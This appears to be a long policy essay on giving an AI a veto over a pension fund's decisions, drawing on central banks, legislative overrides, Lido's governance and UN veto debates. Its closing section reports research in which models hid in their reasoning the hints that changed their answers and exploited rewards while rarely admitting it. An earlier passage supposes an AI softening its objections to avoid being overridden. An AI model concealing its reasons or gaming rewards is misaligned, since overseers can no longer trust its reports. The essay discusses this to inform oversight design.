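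Take the banker with a λ of 0.25, and assume that people expect 1% inflation because large shocks are rare. In a normal year the government would prefer 1.67%, but overriding the banker would reduce its loss by only 0.33. After the oil shock it would prefer 3.67% to the banker's 2.2%, and overriding would reduce its loss by 1.61. If the act of overriding itself adds 1 to the government's loss, the government leaves the banker alone in normal years but would step in after the shock. The banker foresees this and raises inflation to about 2.5%, just enough that an override would no longer reduce the government's total loss.

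If the penalty for overriding the banker were below 0.33, the government would do it even in normal years. People would expect this, and the inflation bias would come back. If the penalty were above 1.61, the banker could ignore the government even after the shock.

An operator who can privately edit an AI's instructions can override its veto with almost no consequences. Dismissing a central bank governor makes headlines, but nobody outside the pension fund would notice a changed prompt. If the mayor's staff can make that change, the trustees have not committed themselves to anything, however strict the charter looks. The charter has to make an override politically difficult, for instance by requiring the fund to publish any change to the model or its instructions before it takes effect.

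However, the fund probably should not want its AI to act like Lohmann's banker. If the AI softened its objections to avoid an override, the trustees would not get its honest estimate. It would be better for the AI to keep objecting and for people to override it openly in extreme circumstances.

### Does independence lower inflation?

In a classic study, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, but 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had the least independent. Independence made no clear difference to growth or unemployment, or to how much they varied.

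These results look almost too good, because Rogoff's theory predicts that a conservative central banker should make output less stable. Either the loss of stability was too small to detect in 16 countries, or something other than independence was keeping inflation low.

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrialised countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation. Legal independence means little if a president can replace any governor who refuses to cut rates. Presidents of Turkey and the United States have pressed their central banks for lower rates.

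Adam Posen made the main objection to this research in the 1990s. He argued that laws do not enforce themselves, and that banks stay independent where powerful groups, especially in finance, oppose inflation and would push to keep it low under any law. Germany's public also had bitter memories of the hyperinflation of 1923. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) likewise found that central bank independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade.

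New Zealand shows how hard it is to separate the effect of central bank independence on inflation from other causes. The law that made its central bank independent took effect in 1990 and became a model for other countries. But inflation had already fallen from about 16% in 1987 to about 6% in 1989, and the government that passed the law was already determined to lower inflation.

Later work has not settled the question. In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined the results of 59 studies and found that independence reduced inflation, even after they corrected for journals' preference for striking results. In a separate paper that year, they examined more than 100 countries and found a significant effect in only a minority. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank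 more independence, especially in the more democratic countries.

Central bank independence and low inflation tend to go together, but nobody knows how much of the low inflation is due to the laws that grant independence. The evidence for an AI veto would have the same weakness. The boards most willing to accept a veto on risky investments are probably those that were already careful, so comparing them with other boards would make the veto look more effective than it is.

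### How three governments can overrule their central banks

Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom each have a procedure for overruling an independent central bank:

| | Australia | New Zealand | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Governor-General, on the government's advice | The Governor-General, on the minister's advice | The Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor |
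| What they can change | The bank's policy | The bank's economic objective | The bank's monetary policy |
| Condition | The Treasurer and the bank's board have failed to agree | None specified | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it |
| What becomes public | The order and a statement from each side | The order | The order |
| Parliament's role | Receives the documents within 15 sitting days | Can disallow the order | Both houses must approve the order within 28 days, or it lapses |
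| Time limit | None specified | 12 months, renewable | Three months |

The Australian procedure puts the most emphasis on blame. Under the Reserve Bank Act, as amended by the Parliament of Australia (2025), the Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy it has imposed. Parliament also receives the board's account of the dispute, so if inflation then rises, voters can read the warning that the government rejected.

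In 2023 an independent review recommended abolishing the procedure, and the government's original bill would have done so for monetary policy. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Introduction* (2024) to its report on the bill gives the review's reasons, including that inflation had been higher in countries where governments intervened. That comparison has the same problem as the wider research, since governments that intervene may already care less about inflation.

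Several witnesses defended the government's power to overrule the Reserve Bank's board in the committee's *Views on the bill* (2024). The economist Steven Hamilton recalled that in the 1930s the Commonwealth Bank, then Australia's central bank, refused to lend the government money to fund its spending plans, and the government had no recourse. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the Reserve Bank, warned that without a procedure for overruling the board, a government in a crisis would rush through a new law. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute thought that ministers who could not overrule the board openly might pressure its members in private.

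Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, replied that no government had ever used the power and that it belonged to ministers, not Parliament. Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a law. He also thought it unhealthy to keep open the possibility of a direct confrontation between ministers and the bank.

The defenders won when the government kept the power in a deal with the Greens, according to InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024). The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024*, which came into force in March 2025, repealed only the part of the section about keeping the government informed and replaced it with a similar duty.

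A Treasury official told the senators that New Zealand had no comparable power. He may have meant that New Zealand's ministers can't set interest rates. But under the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*, as it stood in November 2025, they can replace the objective the bank pursues when it sets rates, which could have much the same effect.

New Zealand's law also discourages private pressure. The finance minister can direct the bank to buy or sell foreign currency, and can sometimes delay telling the public. If the bank considers the direction inconsistent with its economic objective, it can refuse, and the minister then has to change the objective by a published order. A charter could treat an AI's operator the same way, so that an instruction that conflicts with the AI's written purpose has no effect until the council publicly changes that purpose.

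The British power is the most tightly limited. Under the UK Parliament's *Bank of England Act 1998*, an order suspends the bank's normal objectives while it lasts. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, describe the power as never used. Ministers can guide the bank more gently through a letter the Chancellor must write at least once a year, explaining the bank's objectives in more detail. The pension fund's council could write a similar letter about its AI's veto to correct small problems before they caused a crisis.

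Australia had never used its override power by 2024 either, and no use of New Zealand's is publicly known. Governments and central banks may rarely disagree badly enough to trigger an override, or the banks may have given way first, as Lohmann's banker does. An unused override on an AI veto would be just as hard to interpret, though an AI that didn't know about the override could hardly have given way because of it.

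Governments can also change the bank's objectives by ordinary legislation. New Zealand added employment to its central bank's objectives in 2019. After a change of government, the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023* removed it, and the bill went through every stage in the House in a single day. The bank's independence depends more on politicians' reluctance to change its objectives this way than on its override clause.

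### Tucker's tests for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in his book *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should give power to an agency that politicians do not control from day to day. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his answer. There should be a wide public debate first, and the case should then meet seven criteria:

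- Legislators can specify the goal.
- Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
- Governments have trouble making a believable commitment to a settled policy.
- There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and experts outside it can judge them.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values, and will not shift political power.
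- The legislature can oversee both the agency and the system it works under.
- Society can give officials enough prestige that they want to protect their reputations by pursuing the goal.

Expertise is not on the list, because experts can advise politicians and leave the decision to them. This is a practical reason, in addition to Estlund's moral one, why an AI's accuracy alone would not justify a veto. For a veto to be justified, the trustees would also have to be tempted to ignore advice they understood.

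Even central banks are not always easy to hold accountable. *Money and Banking* argues that the US Federal Reserve's work on interest rates is much easier to monitor than its work on financial stability, where the law sets no measurable goal and much of the information about individual banks is confidential. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Reforms needed to improve the Bank of England's performance and accountability* (2023) warned of a "democratic deficit" because the Bank's responsibilities had grown faster than Parliament's scrutiny of them.

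The last test does not suit an AI, which has no career to lose, so the prestige would have to belong to the official who answers for it. Tucker's rules for designing an agency also call for two separate approvals of each appointment, so that no single politician can fill a committee with allies. Similarly, the pension fund could require both the council and the board to approve its choice of model.

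### A solvency limit and an ethics veto

In slides for a later talk, also called *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) reduces the decision about whether to delegate to three questions, about settled preferences, commitment and distribution. Together with his requirement that people can monitor the results, these give very different answers for two vetoes the pension fund might consider:

| Question | Veto over proposals that breach a solvency limit | Veto over unethical investments |
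|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear and settled goal? | Yes, if the council sets a number | No, because members disagree |
| Is there a commitment problem? | Yes, since the costs arrive after the next election | Usually not |
| Can people measure the result? | Mostly, but it depends on assumptions | No |
| Does the AI make large choices between groups or values? | Few, if the council chooses the limit | Yes |

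Suppose the fund owes pensions worth $1 billion in today's money and expects to have $950 million at the end of the year, so it is 95% funded. The council has set a minimum of 90% and lets the AI block any proposal that would take the fund from above that level to below it. In an election year, the mayor asks the trustees to let the city skip its $60 million contribution. Skipping it would leave the fund with $890 million, or 89% of what it owes, so the AI blocks the proposal.

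This veto addresses a real commitment problem, because the mayor gets to spend the money now and somebody else will have to find it later. Everyone already understands that skipping the contribution weakens the fund, so a written warning would give the trustees no new information.

The weak point is the $1 billion, which depends on how much the fund expects its investments to earn before the pensions fall due. If the pensions fall due in 15 years on average, raising the assumed return from 4% to 5% a year cuts the $1 billion to about $866 million. The fund would then be about 103% funded even without the city's contribution, and the AI would have no grounds to object. Somebody other than the mayor and the trustees must therefore set the assumed return.

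As with the limit on single ventures, a spreadsheet could catch a contribution that is openly skipped, but an AI could also catch one that is disguised. For example, the city might pay its $60 million in full and then sell the fund an old bus depot for $60 million more than it is worth. The AI could compare the price with recent sales of similar land, and the trustees could check the comparison.

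A higher minimum protects pensioners at the expense of today's taxpayers, and a lower one does the reverse, but the council makes that choice in advance and voters can hold it responsible. There should be an override for emergencies, but it should be hard to use. If a flood destroyed half the city's tax base, skipping a contribution might be the right decision, just as some extra inflation is right after Lohmann's extreme shock.

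The ethics veto would make the AI's position much more political. Some members of the fund may object to arms manufacturers, while others think their country needs them for its defence. Some may want to sell shares in a gas company that employs their neighbours. As with the leafleting ban, nobody can tell from the accounts who is right, and trustees who change their minds may simply have been persuaded.

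Advice would serve the board better here. The AI could report which investments conflict with the fund's ethical policy and which members' interests are at stake before the trustees vote. The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* argues that the public does not want independent agencies to make big choices about basic values. It adds that no neat line separates politics from administration, so deciding which choices count as political is itself a political decision. The council, not the AI's developer or operator, should decide which ethical questions are settled enough to delegate.

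Some ethical vetoes may be suitable for delegation. Suppose the council, after a public debate, bans investment in companies that make cluster bombs and publishes a list of them. The trustees might later be tempted to break the ban when those companies' shares are rising. An AI could search the thousands of holdings inside an investment fund, find a company on the list and block the purchase of the fund, and a trustee could confirm the match in minutes. This veto passes much the same tests as the solvency limit because the council has already made the ethical choice.

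## How should a veto be delayed, overridden or reversed?

Nobody is known to have used the powers to overrule central banks in Australia, New Zealand or Britain, so we can learn little from them about how overrides work in practice. Legislatures have much more experience with overrides. Congress often tries to override a president's veto, the House of Commons can pass bills without the House of Lords' consent after a delay, and Canadian provinces pass laws that courts can't strike down. These arrangements differ in who can set an objection aside, what majority they need, how long they must wait and what political consequences they face.

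### Two-thirds of Congress

Congress can override a US president's veto if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree, but it rarely does. Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents* counts 2,596 vetoes and 112 overrides up to December 2024, a rate of about 4%. But more than 1,000 of those were pocket vetoes, which happen when the president leaves a bill unsigned and Congress adjourns before the president's ten days to consider it are up. Congress can't override these, and without them the rate is about 7%. Congress has overridden a larger share of vetoes of appropriations bills, 12 of 83 by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

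Two votes in January 2026 show how quickly support for a bill can fall after a veto. President Trump had vetoed one bill to help pay for a water pipeline in Colorado and another to give the Miccosukee Tribe more control over part of the Everglades. Both had passed unanimously, according to CBS News' *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously*. Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026) reports House override votes of 248 to 177 and 236 to 188, which were 36 and 47 votes short. The bills were the same, but voting for them now meant publicly opposing the president. According to the Associated Press report in Newsday, Republicans did not want to fight him in an election year over bills of little national significance.

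An AI advisor doesn't lead a political party, but the people behind it may. Suppose overriding the AI takes the votes of four out of five pension trustees, and three of the five owe their seats to the mayor. If the mayor likes the AI's objection, the override will probably fail even if all five trustees think the AI is wrong. In small groups, rounding can also raise the threshold. A two-thirds rule on a board of five requires four votes, which is 80%.

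### The Lords' veto becomes a delay

Britain's unelected House of Lords could once reject any bill. In 1909 the Lords rejected a Liberal budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. After two general elections and a threat to create hundreds of Liberal peers, they gave way and passed the Parliament Act 1911. The Act let them delay a bill on taxes or spending for only a month. Most other bills could become law without their consent if the Commons passed them in three successive sessions over at least two years. The Parliament Act 1949 reduced this to two sessions and one year.

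The Commons needs only an ordinary majority, but that majority has to last. This requirement guards well against panic or passing enthusiasm, but poorly against a majority with a lasting reason to do the wrong thing. If the mayor controls three pension trustees, for example, they will still want the property venture after a 30-day wait.

Only seven Acts had become law in this way by 2004, including that year's ban on hunting foxes with dogs. Usually the two chambers compromise, because the government doesn't want to wait a year and the Lords know they would eventually lose.

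Even a delay can defeat a proposal. The Lords first rejected a bill for Irish self-government in January 1913. It became law under the 1911 Act in September 1914, after the First World War had begun. Parliament suspended it at once, and it never took effect. For the pension fund, a 30-day suspensive veto is effectively absolute if the seller's offer closes in 20 days.

The Parliament Acts also require the Commons to pass essentially the same bill each time, though the bill can include the Lords' own amendments. A charter needs a similar exception so that trustees can correct a proposal without restarting the AI's 30 days. Otherwise, they would have a reason to leave the mistakes in.

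### Canada's notwithstanding clause

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law applies despite certain rights, including equality and freedom of religion. The declaration requires only an ordinary majority and no waiting period. It lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Legislatures normally sit for no more than five years, so voters get a chance to replace the members before it lapses.

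The time limit has made a difference at least once. In 1988 the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French, and Quebec used the clause to keep the ban for outdoor signs. In 1993, with the five years nearly over, Quebec allowed other languages as long as French was more prominent.

Provinces other than Quebec hardly used the clause for decades, but several have used it since 2021. Ontario used it in 2021 to limit political advertising by outside groups. In 2023 Saskatchewan used it to require parents' consent before schools call a child under 16 by a new name or pronoun. Alberta used it in 2025 to end a teachers' strike and to protect three laws affecting transgender people.

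How much a government suffers politically for using the clause depends on who gets hurt. When Ontario used it to ban a strike by education workers in 2022, unions threatened much wider strikes, and the government repealed the law within two weeks. Quebec's government has suffered much less for Bill 21, a 2019 law that bans teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Most of the people it restricts belong to small minorities, and Quebec has already renewed the override once. Governments therefore tend to suffer least for using an easy override when it harms people who have little power to resist. Mulcair (2026), in *The Quebec Supreme Court ruling was the tip of the intolerance iceberg*, warns that provincial premiers are turning the clause into a weapon against minorities.

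The Supreme Court of Canada upheld almost all of Bill 21, Quebec's secularism law, on 27 November 2026. Quebec had invoked the notwithstanding clause when it passed the law, before any court could rule on it. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, regards this as an implicit admission that the law violated the Charter. Six of the seven judges still found that Quebec had used the clause validly, according to the court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Richard Wagner's opinion that a valid override needs neither an earlier court decision nor any substantive justification.

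All seven judges agreed that Bill 21 could not ban face coverings for members of Quebec's legislature, because the clause does not apply to democratic rights. The Parliament Acts similarly let the Lords keep an absolute veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years. In both countries, a majority can override many objections, but it can't use the same procedure to weaken voters' control over the legislature. The pension fund's charter could likewise let trustees override the AI on investments but leave the city council to decide on any objection to abolishing the pensioners' seat.

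The judges were less clear about whether a court can still declare that a law violates rights when the clause keeps it in force. Langlois' *UR Pride case* explains that Quebec's appeal court had decided it couldn't, while Saskatchewan's had decided it could. CBA National reports that the Supreme Court split four to three in favour of such declarations. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this settles the matter, because three of the four would have struck down the law on other grounds, so only one of them directly faced the question. Nine judges will hear the Saskatchewan case in March 2027. In *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026), lawyers say that declarations could lead to more challenges to laws that use the clause.

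A pension board could also override its AI in advance by voting that the AI cannot veto a particular venture. If that vote also stopped the AI from reviewing the venture, the trustees would not know what objections they had overridden. It would be better to let the AI review the venture and publish any objection, which would not be binding but would be on record if the venture failed.

### Does an easy override keep a dialogue going?

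The American legal scholar Mark Tushnet uses the term "weak-form review" for systems in which courts assess laws but legislatures can quickly have the last word. Canada's notwithstanding clause and Britain's declaration of incompatibility both work this way. Stephen Gardbaum calls this approach the new Commonwealth model and defends it as a middle way in which courts can alert legislators to rights they overlooked, while legislators remain responsible for the final decision.

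Supporters often describe this as a dialogue. In 1997 the Canadian scholars Peter Hogg and Allison Bushell studied 65 cases in which courts had struck down laws under the Charter. They found that legislatures had responded in all but 13, usually with a revised law that had the same aim. Critics objected that many of these responses were closer to obedience than dialogue, because the legislature did what the court had told it to do.

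Tushnet worried that weak-form review, which lets legislatures override courts, might not stay weak. A court has a de facto veto if legislators nearly always give way, but its judgments protect nobody if legislators override them whenever it is convenient. Gardbaum accepted that Canada's notwithstanding clause, which allows such overrides, had fallen into such disuse that courts there came close to having the final say, but several provinces now use it without waiting for a court to object.

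British courts have gained influence that the law does not formally give them. They have issued only a few dozen declarations of incompatibility since 2000. None forced Parliament to act, but Parliament has changed the law in nearly every case that survived an appeal. In 2004, for example, the highest court issued a declaration against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial, and Parliament replaced the policy within months. The best-known exception is prisoners' right to vote, on which the government made only a small administrative change more than ten years after a declaration in 2007.

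One reason for this compliance is that people who win a declaration can still take their case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Britain under international law. Letting pensioners take an AI's objection and the trustees' reply to a regulator could similarly strengthen the trustees' duty to respond.

Whether overrides become routine seems to depend at least as much on the order of events as on how easy overriding is, because nobody can answer an objection that has not yet been made. An ordinary majority on the pension board could have the power to override the AI and still take its objections seriously, if the trustees had to read each objection and publish their answer before voting.

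### A delay that software enforces

A delay written into software is harder to avoid than one in a legislature's timetable, which a legislature in a hurry can usually change. Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, has used a software delay since 2025. It pools customers' ether, Ethereum's currency, and earns rewards by using it to help run the network. Customers receive a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's software. They might approve a change that endangers the customers' money, so customers can object by locking up their stETH. In this system, called Dual Governance, people make the objections and the software only counts them and enforces the delay, so it is not an AI veto.

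Lido's *Governance Stack* gives the thresholds:

- If less than 1% of all stETH is locked in opposition, an approved change waits three days, plus another 24 hours once it has been scheduled.
- From 1% to 10%, the wait is between 5 and 45 days. It rises steadily with the opposition, so 5.5% would produce a wait of 25 days.
- Above 10%, the objectors can force a "rage quit", in which no change takes effect until they have withdrawn their money.

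Objectors can delay a change but can't cancel it. The LDO holders can cancel it or let it proceed once the wait is over or the objectors have left. Runtime Verification, a firm that reviewed the design, proved that the delay has an upper limit unless there is a rage quit. With the current settings, that limit is a little over 48 days. According to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*, a five-hour window then opens in which pending changes can go ahead regardless of opposition. Without this window, the same objectors could keep restarting the delay.

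Objecting also ties up the objectors' funds. After a rage quit, they must wait at least another 60 days for their ether, and each further rage quit in a row adds 15 days to the wait, up to 180 days. An AI loses nothing by objecting, so its charter might need some other restraint. A limit of six delays a year would be simple, but the AI would then be unable to delay a seventh bad proposal, which could be the worst.

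Two research teams tested the settings before the launch, and Lido's *Dual Governance* summarises their work. CollectifDAO simulated the system and found that the trigger worked reliably between 0.75% and 1.5%. Below that range, a few large holders could force a delay much more easily. The other team, 20squares, used game theory and concluded that the mechanism would mostly work as intended against clearly malicious changes, but was less sure about changes whose effects were unclear. Most proposals that reach a pension board have unclear effects. 20squares also recommended using the veto as a last resort, to avoid long periods of limbo, but Lido wanted it to encourage negotiation as well.

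Here is how the five arrangements compare:

| Objection | Who can set it aside | Votes needed | Delay | Main cost of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president's veto | Both chambers of Congress | Two-thirds of those voting | No fixed wait | Opposing the president |
| Lords' rejection of a bill | House of Commons | Ordinary majority in two sessions | At least a year | Lost time |
| Canadian court's ruling on a law | Parliament or the province | Ordinary majority, renewed every five years | None | High if powerful groups object, otherwise low |
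| UK declaration of incompatibility | Nobody needs to | None | None | Possible defeat at the European Court |
| Lido customers' objection | LDO holders, by waiting | No second vote | 5–45 days, or until objectors leave | Customers withdraw their money |

### When is a delay worth its cost?

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of gaining the pension fund $10 million and a 40% chance of losing it $30 million. The board can decide now, or it can wait for a survey that will settle which outcome to expect. Waiting costs $3 million, but only if the project then goes ahead, because the price will have risen. The average results, in millions of dollars, are:

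| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now, with no way back | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 | −6 |
| Reject the project for good | | 0 |
| Wait, then go ahead only if it is good | 0.6 × (10 − 3) | 4.2 |
| Go ahead now and undo it if it is bad, for a total loss of 3 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 | 4.8 |

If the project is irreversible, an absolute veto saves the fund from an average loss of $6 million, but a suspensive veto does better because it still lets good projects go ahead. If the board can cheaply undo the project, it does best to start at once and learn from the result.

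Real delays don't always settle the doubt. Suppose the board will go ahead after the delay unless somebody has found a problem. Let *r* be the chance that the delay stops a bad project, *L* the loss this avoids and *c* the cost of waiting. The delay saves *L* with probability *r*, and it costs *c* whenever the project goes ahead anyway, so a suspensive veto is worthwhile if:

*r* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *c*

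Equivalently, *r* must be more than *c* ÷ (*L* + *c*). For the irreversible project, that is 3 ÷ 33, or about 9%. Since 40% of such projects are bad, the delay only has to expose about 23% of the bad ones. If the board can undo the project for a total loss of $3 million, *L* is 3 and *r* would have to be more than 50%. That is impossible when only 40% are bad, so the AI should not delay the project.

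However, a board that can undo a project may not do so. The trustees might be reluctant to admit a mistake, or might hope the venture will recover. If they keep a bad project, the fund loses the full $30 million. In this example, starting at once beats waiting only if the chance that they would undo a bad project is above 94%.

A board that accepted all these figures would wait without being forced to, so the suspensive veto helps only if the trustees are too confident or care too little about the loss. With these gains and losses, a board would go straight ahead if it put the chance of success above 91%. The AI can improve on that decision without being an exceptional forecaster, because a mistaken delay costs $3 million while a mistaken purchase costs $30 million.

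### When blocking does the lasting harm

A delay can be harder to undo than the decision it holds up, though people often assume the opposite because the group can still say yes later. Suppose the pension fund owns $50 million of bonds in a company that may soon collapse. The trustees vote to sell, and the AI delays the sale for 30 days. If there is a 20% chance that the company will default in that time and leave the bonds worth $20 million, the delay costs the fund $6 million on average. If the sale turned out to be a mistake, the fund could buy similar bonds, which would cost it perhaps $500,000 in fees and price changes. By the formula above, the delay would be worthwhile only if there were more than a 92% chance that it would stop a mistaken sale.

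In this case selling can be reversed, and waiting is the riskier choice. The same is true when a council votes to repair a dam before the rainy season or a hospital board votes to replace a faulty machine. A rule that lets an AI delay any "major" decision would apply to all three. A safer rule would allow a delay only when the proposal would be harder to undo than the harm from waiting.

At Lido, a delay that protects customers from a harmful change can also hold up the repair of a security flaw, so a committee can pause withdrawals for 11 days while LDO holders decide what to do. But if objectors have triggered a longer delay, the pause could end before the repair takes effect. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* describes a second committee that can extend the pause in that case.

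### Overriding one veto or removing the power

An override sets aside one objection and leaves the veto in place for the next proposal. In the 1990s, Congress gave the president a line-item veto, the power to cancel individual items in spending laws. Bill Clinton used it to cut several Pentagon programmes from the 1998 budget. Congress passed a bill to restore some of them, Clinton vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode him (Brookings, 2024). This saved those programmes, but Clinton could still cut others until the Supreme Court ruled the line-item veto unconstitutional later in 1998.

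The pension board should override its AI if one objection is wrong, and ask for the AI's veto to be revoked if its objections are often wrong. The charter has to keep these two procedures separate. If an override takes four votes but abolishing the veto takes only three, the mayor's three trustees can avoid needing a fourth vote by abolishing the veto, approving the property venture and restoring the veto the next day.

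Similarly, in 1949 the Commons used the procedure in the 1911 Act to shorten, without the Lords' consent, the time that the Act let them delay bills. Britain's highest court ruled in 2005 that this was lawful. The Lords' protection against a determined Commons majority was therefore weaker than the original Act's two-year delay suggested.

If the trustees could revoke the AI's veto power at any time, they could do so to get around a particular objection. To prevent this, the charter could let only the city council revoke the power, or let the trustees revoke it only for proposals introduced at least three months later. The charter would still need a way to switch off a system that hackers had taken over, and a human reviewer could decide on any proposals the AI had blocked before the shutdown.

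Lido separates the two powers in much the same way. After a year of deadlock, a Tiebreaker Committee can push through stuck changes without turning off Dual Governance. A separate Emergency Committee can turn Dual Governance off, but only once.

### Expiry dates and emergency exceptions

The Emergency Committee was also meant to be temporary. It was set up to protect customers from undiscovered bugs during the first year, and its powers were due to expire on 20 June 2026. Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance* includes a proposal to extend them to June 2027, partly because AI tools were finding more and more flaws in software that experts had already audited. All seven members agreed to stay on. *What the vote is about* shows that the proposal then went to LDO holders in a single vote with three unrelated changes, one of which raised a spending limit from $250,000 every three months to $5 million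 every six.

The reason for the extension was sensible, but it may justify another extension in June 2027 just as well. An expiry date forces somebody to ask for more time, but it doesn't ensure that anyone examines the request. That depends on how the group votes, so the renewal of an AI veto should have a separate vote. The council should make the decision rather than the operator, who may be paid to run the system. If the council does nothing, the veto should lapse. Otherwise, a veto that nobody supported could survive because nobody found time to abolish it.

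How long the veto should last depends partly on how quickly evidence accumulates. If the AI blocks only two proposals a year, trustees will have almost no evidence of its judgement after one year. But with a ten-year period, most of the trustees who agreed to the veto will have left before anyone reviews it. Canada's five-year limit has the advantage that an election falls within it. A pension fund could similarly schedule the renewal for a few months after each council election, when the new councillors have had time to study the record.

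The council may have approved the veto because of the record of a model that the operator has since replaced. The charter could end the veto whenever the operator replaces the model, and let the new model give only advice until the council has seen how it performs. This would be impractical if every small update counted as a replacement, so the fund could instead suspend the veto only if an update changed more than a few of the AI's answers on old proposals.

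Emergency exceptions carry the opposite risk, that trustees will use them to avoid an inconvenient objection. Lido's committee can pause withdrawals for 11 days, but only if three of its six members agree. The pause ends automatically unless LDO holders extend it, and the committee loses the power after using it once, which gives it good reason to save the pause for a real emergency.

The pension trustees could have a similar power to act at once despite a suspensive veto, provided the council reviews the decision within 28 days. This would work well if they moved money into cash during a market panic, because the council could tell them to move it back. It would work badly for the property venture, because the council can't make the seller return the money. The emergency exception should therefore cover only steps the fund can undo, plus sales like that of the failing company's bonds, where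 waiting is riskier than selling.

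## What would an AI have to disclose, and who would answer for its veto?

Trustees need to know why the AI objected and who influenced it before they can sensibly override an objection, and so does a council deciding whether to renew the veto. Courts and central banks meet the same need by publishing their reasons. The loser of a lawsuit can look for mistakes in the judgment and appeal, others can use it to predict what the judges will allow, and critics can challenge the reasoning as well as the result.

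The Bank of England publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings, including how each member voted. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the Chancellor. Rost points out that central banks' explanations are useful because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge their quality.

### How the United Nations debates its vetoes

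For decades, the UN had no regular procedure for questioning a permanent member of the Security Council about a veto. In 2012 five small countries, including Singapore and Switzerland, proposed that any state casting a veto circulate an explanation to all UN members. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), they withdrew the proposal after the permanent members opposed it and the UN's top lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority.

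The UN General Assembly adopted a milder rule in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (resolution 76/262) requires the Assembly to meet within 10 working days of a veto to debate the situation, unless it is already discussing it in an emergency special session. The state that cast the veto may speak first. The Assembly invites the Security Council to send a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate. The state does not have to explain its veto, but Security Council Report found that every state that had cast one had chosen to speak.

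United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) counts 20 vetoes since the resolution. Fourteen led to debates under the new rule, none of which produced a resolution, and the Assembly took up the other six in emergency sessions. The Assembly has since held at least two more debates, including one on 1 October 2026 about a veto by China and Russia on a panel of experts on Iran sanctions. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) notes that a debate does not override the veto.

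There is little sign that having to debate vetoes in the Assembly makes states more reluctant to use them. The permanent members blocked seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. About two and a half years after the rule was adopted, a Russian diplomat told the Assembly that vetoes had become almost three times as common as in the comparable period before (Evstigneeva, in *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a UNGA Meeting*). Russia had cast many of those vetoes itself, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave the permanent members more to disagree about, so the increase doesn't show that the debates backfired.

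The explanations can still help whoever drafts the next proposal. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have extended the UN mission in Western Sahara, ending a peacekeeping operation that had lasted 35 years. Russia objected that the draft prejudged negotiations by calling Morocco's autonomy plan their "only basis". According to Gaston's *Beyond the Veto*, Russia's own draft would have renewed the existing mandate, so other members could see roughly what Russia would accept. Pension trustees would also benefit from an objection that identifies the offending part of a proposal and what would replace it.

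The resolution does not apply to vetoes that states only threaten, so no debate follows if diplomats drop a draft because they expect a veto. The pension fund would have the same gap if staff privately tested a proposal on the AI and then abandoned it, so the fund should record those tests too.

A pension fund could copy the UN's rule by requiring a hearing before a council committee within 10 working days of each AI veto. If the UN debates put any pressure on governments, they do so by embarrassing them. Nobody can embarrass an AI, so its operator would have to attend and answer questions.

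### Do an AI's stated reasons reveal why it objected?

The operator would probably first read out the AI's own explanation. Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any conclusion, and researchers have tested whether these justifications include what actually led to the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the suggested answer after seeing the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models were not just being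 brief.

The same researchers trained models on tasks where they could earn a reward by following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

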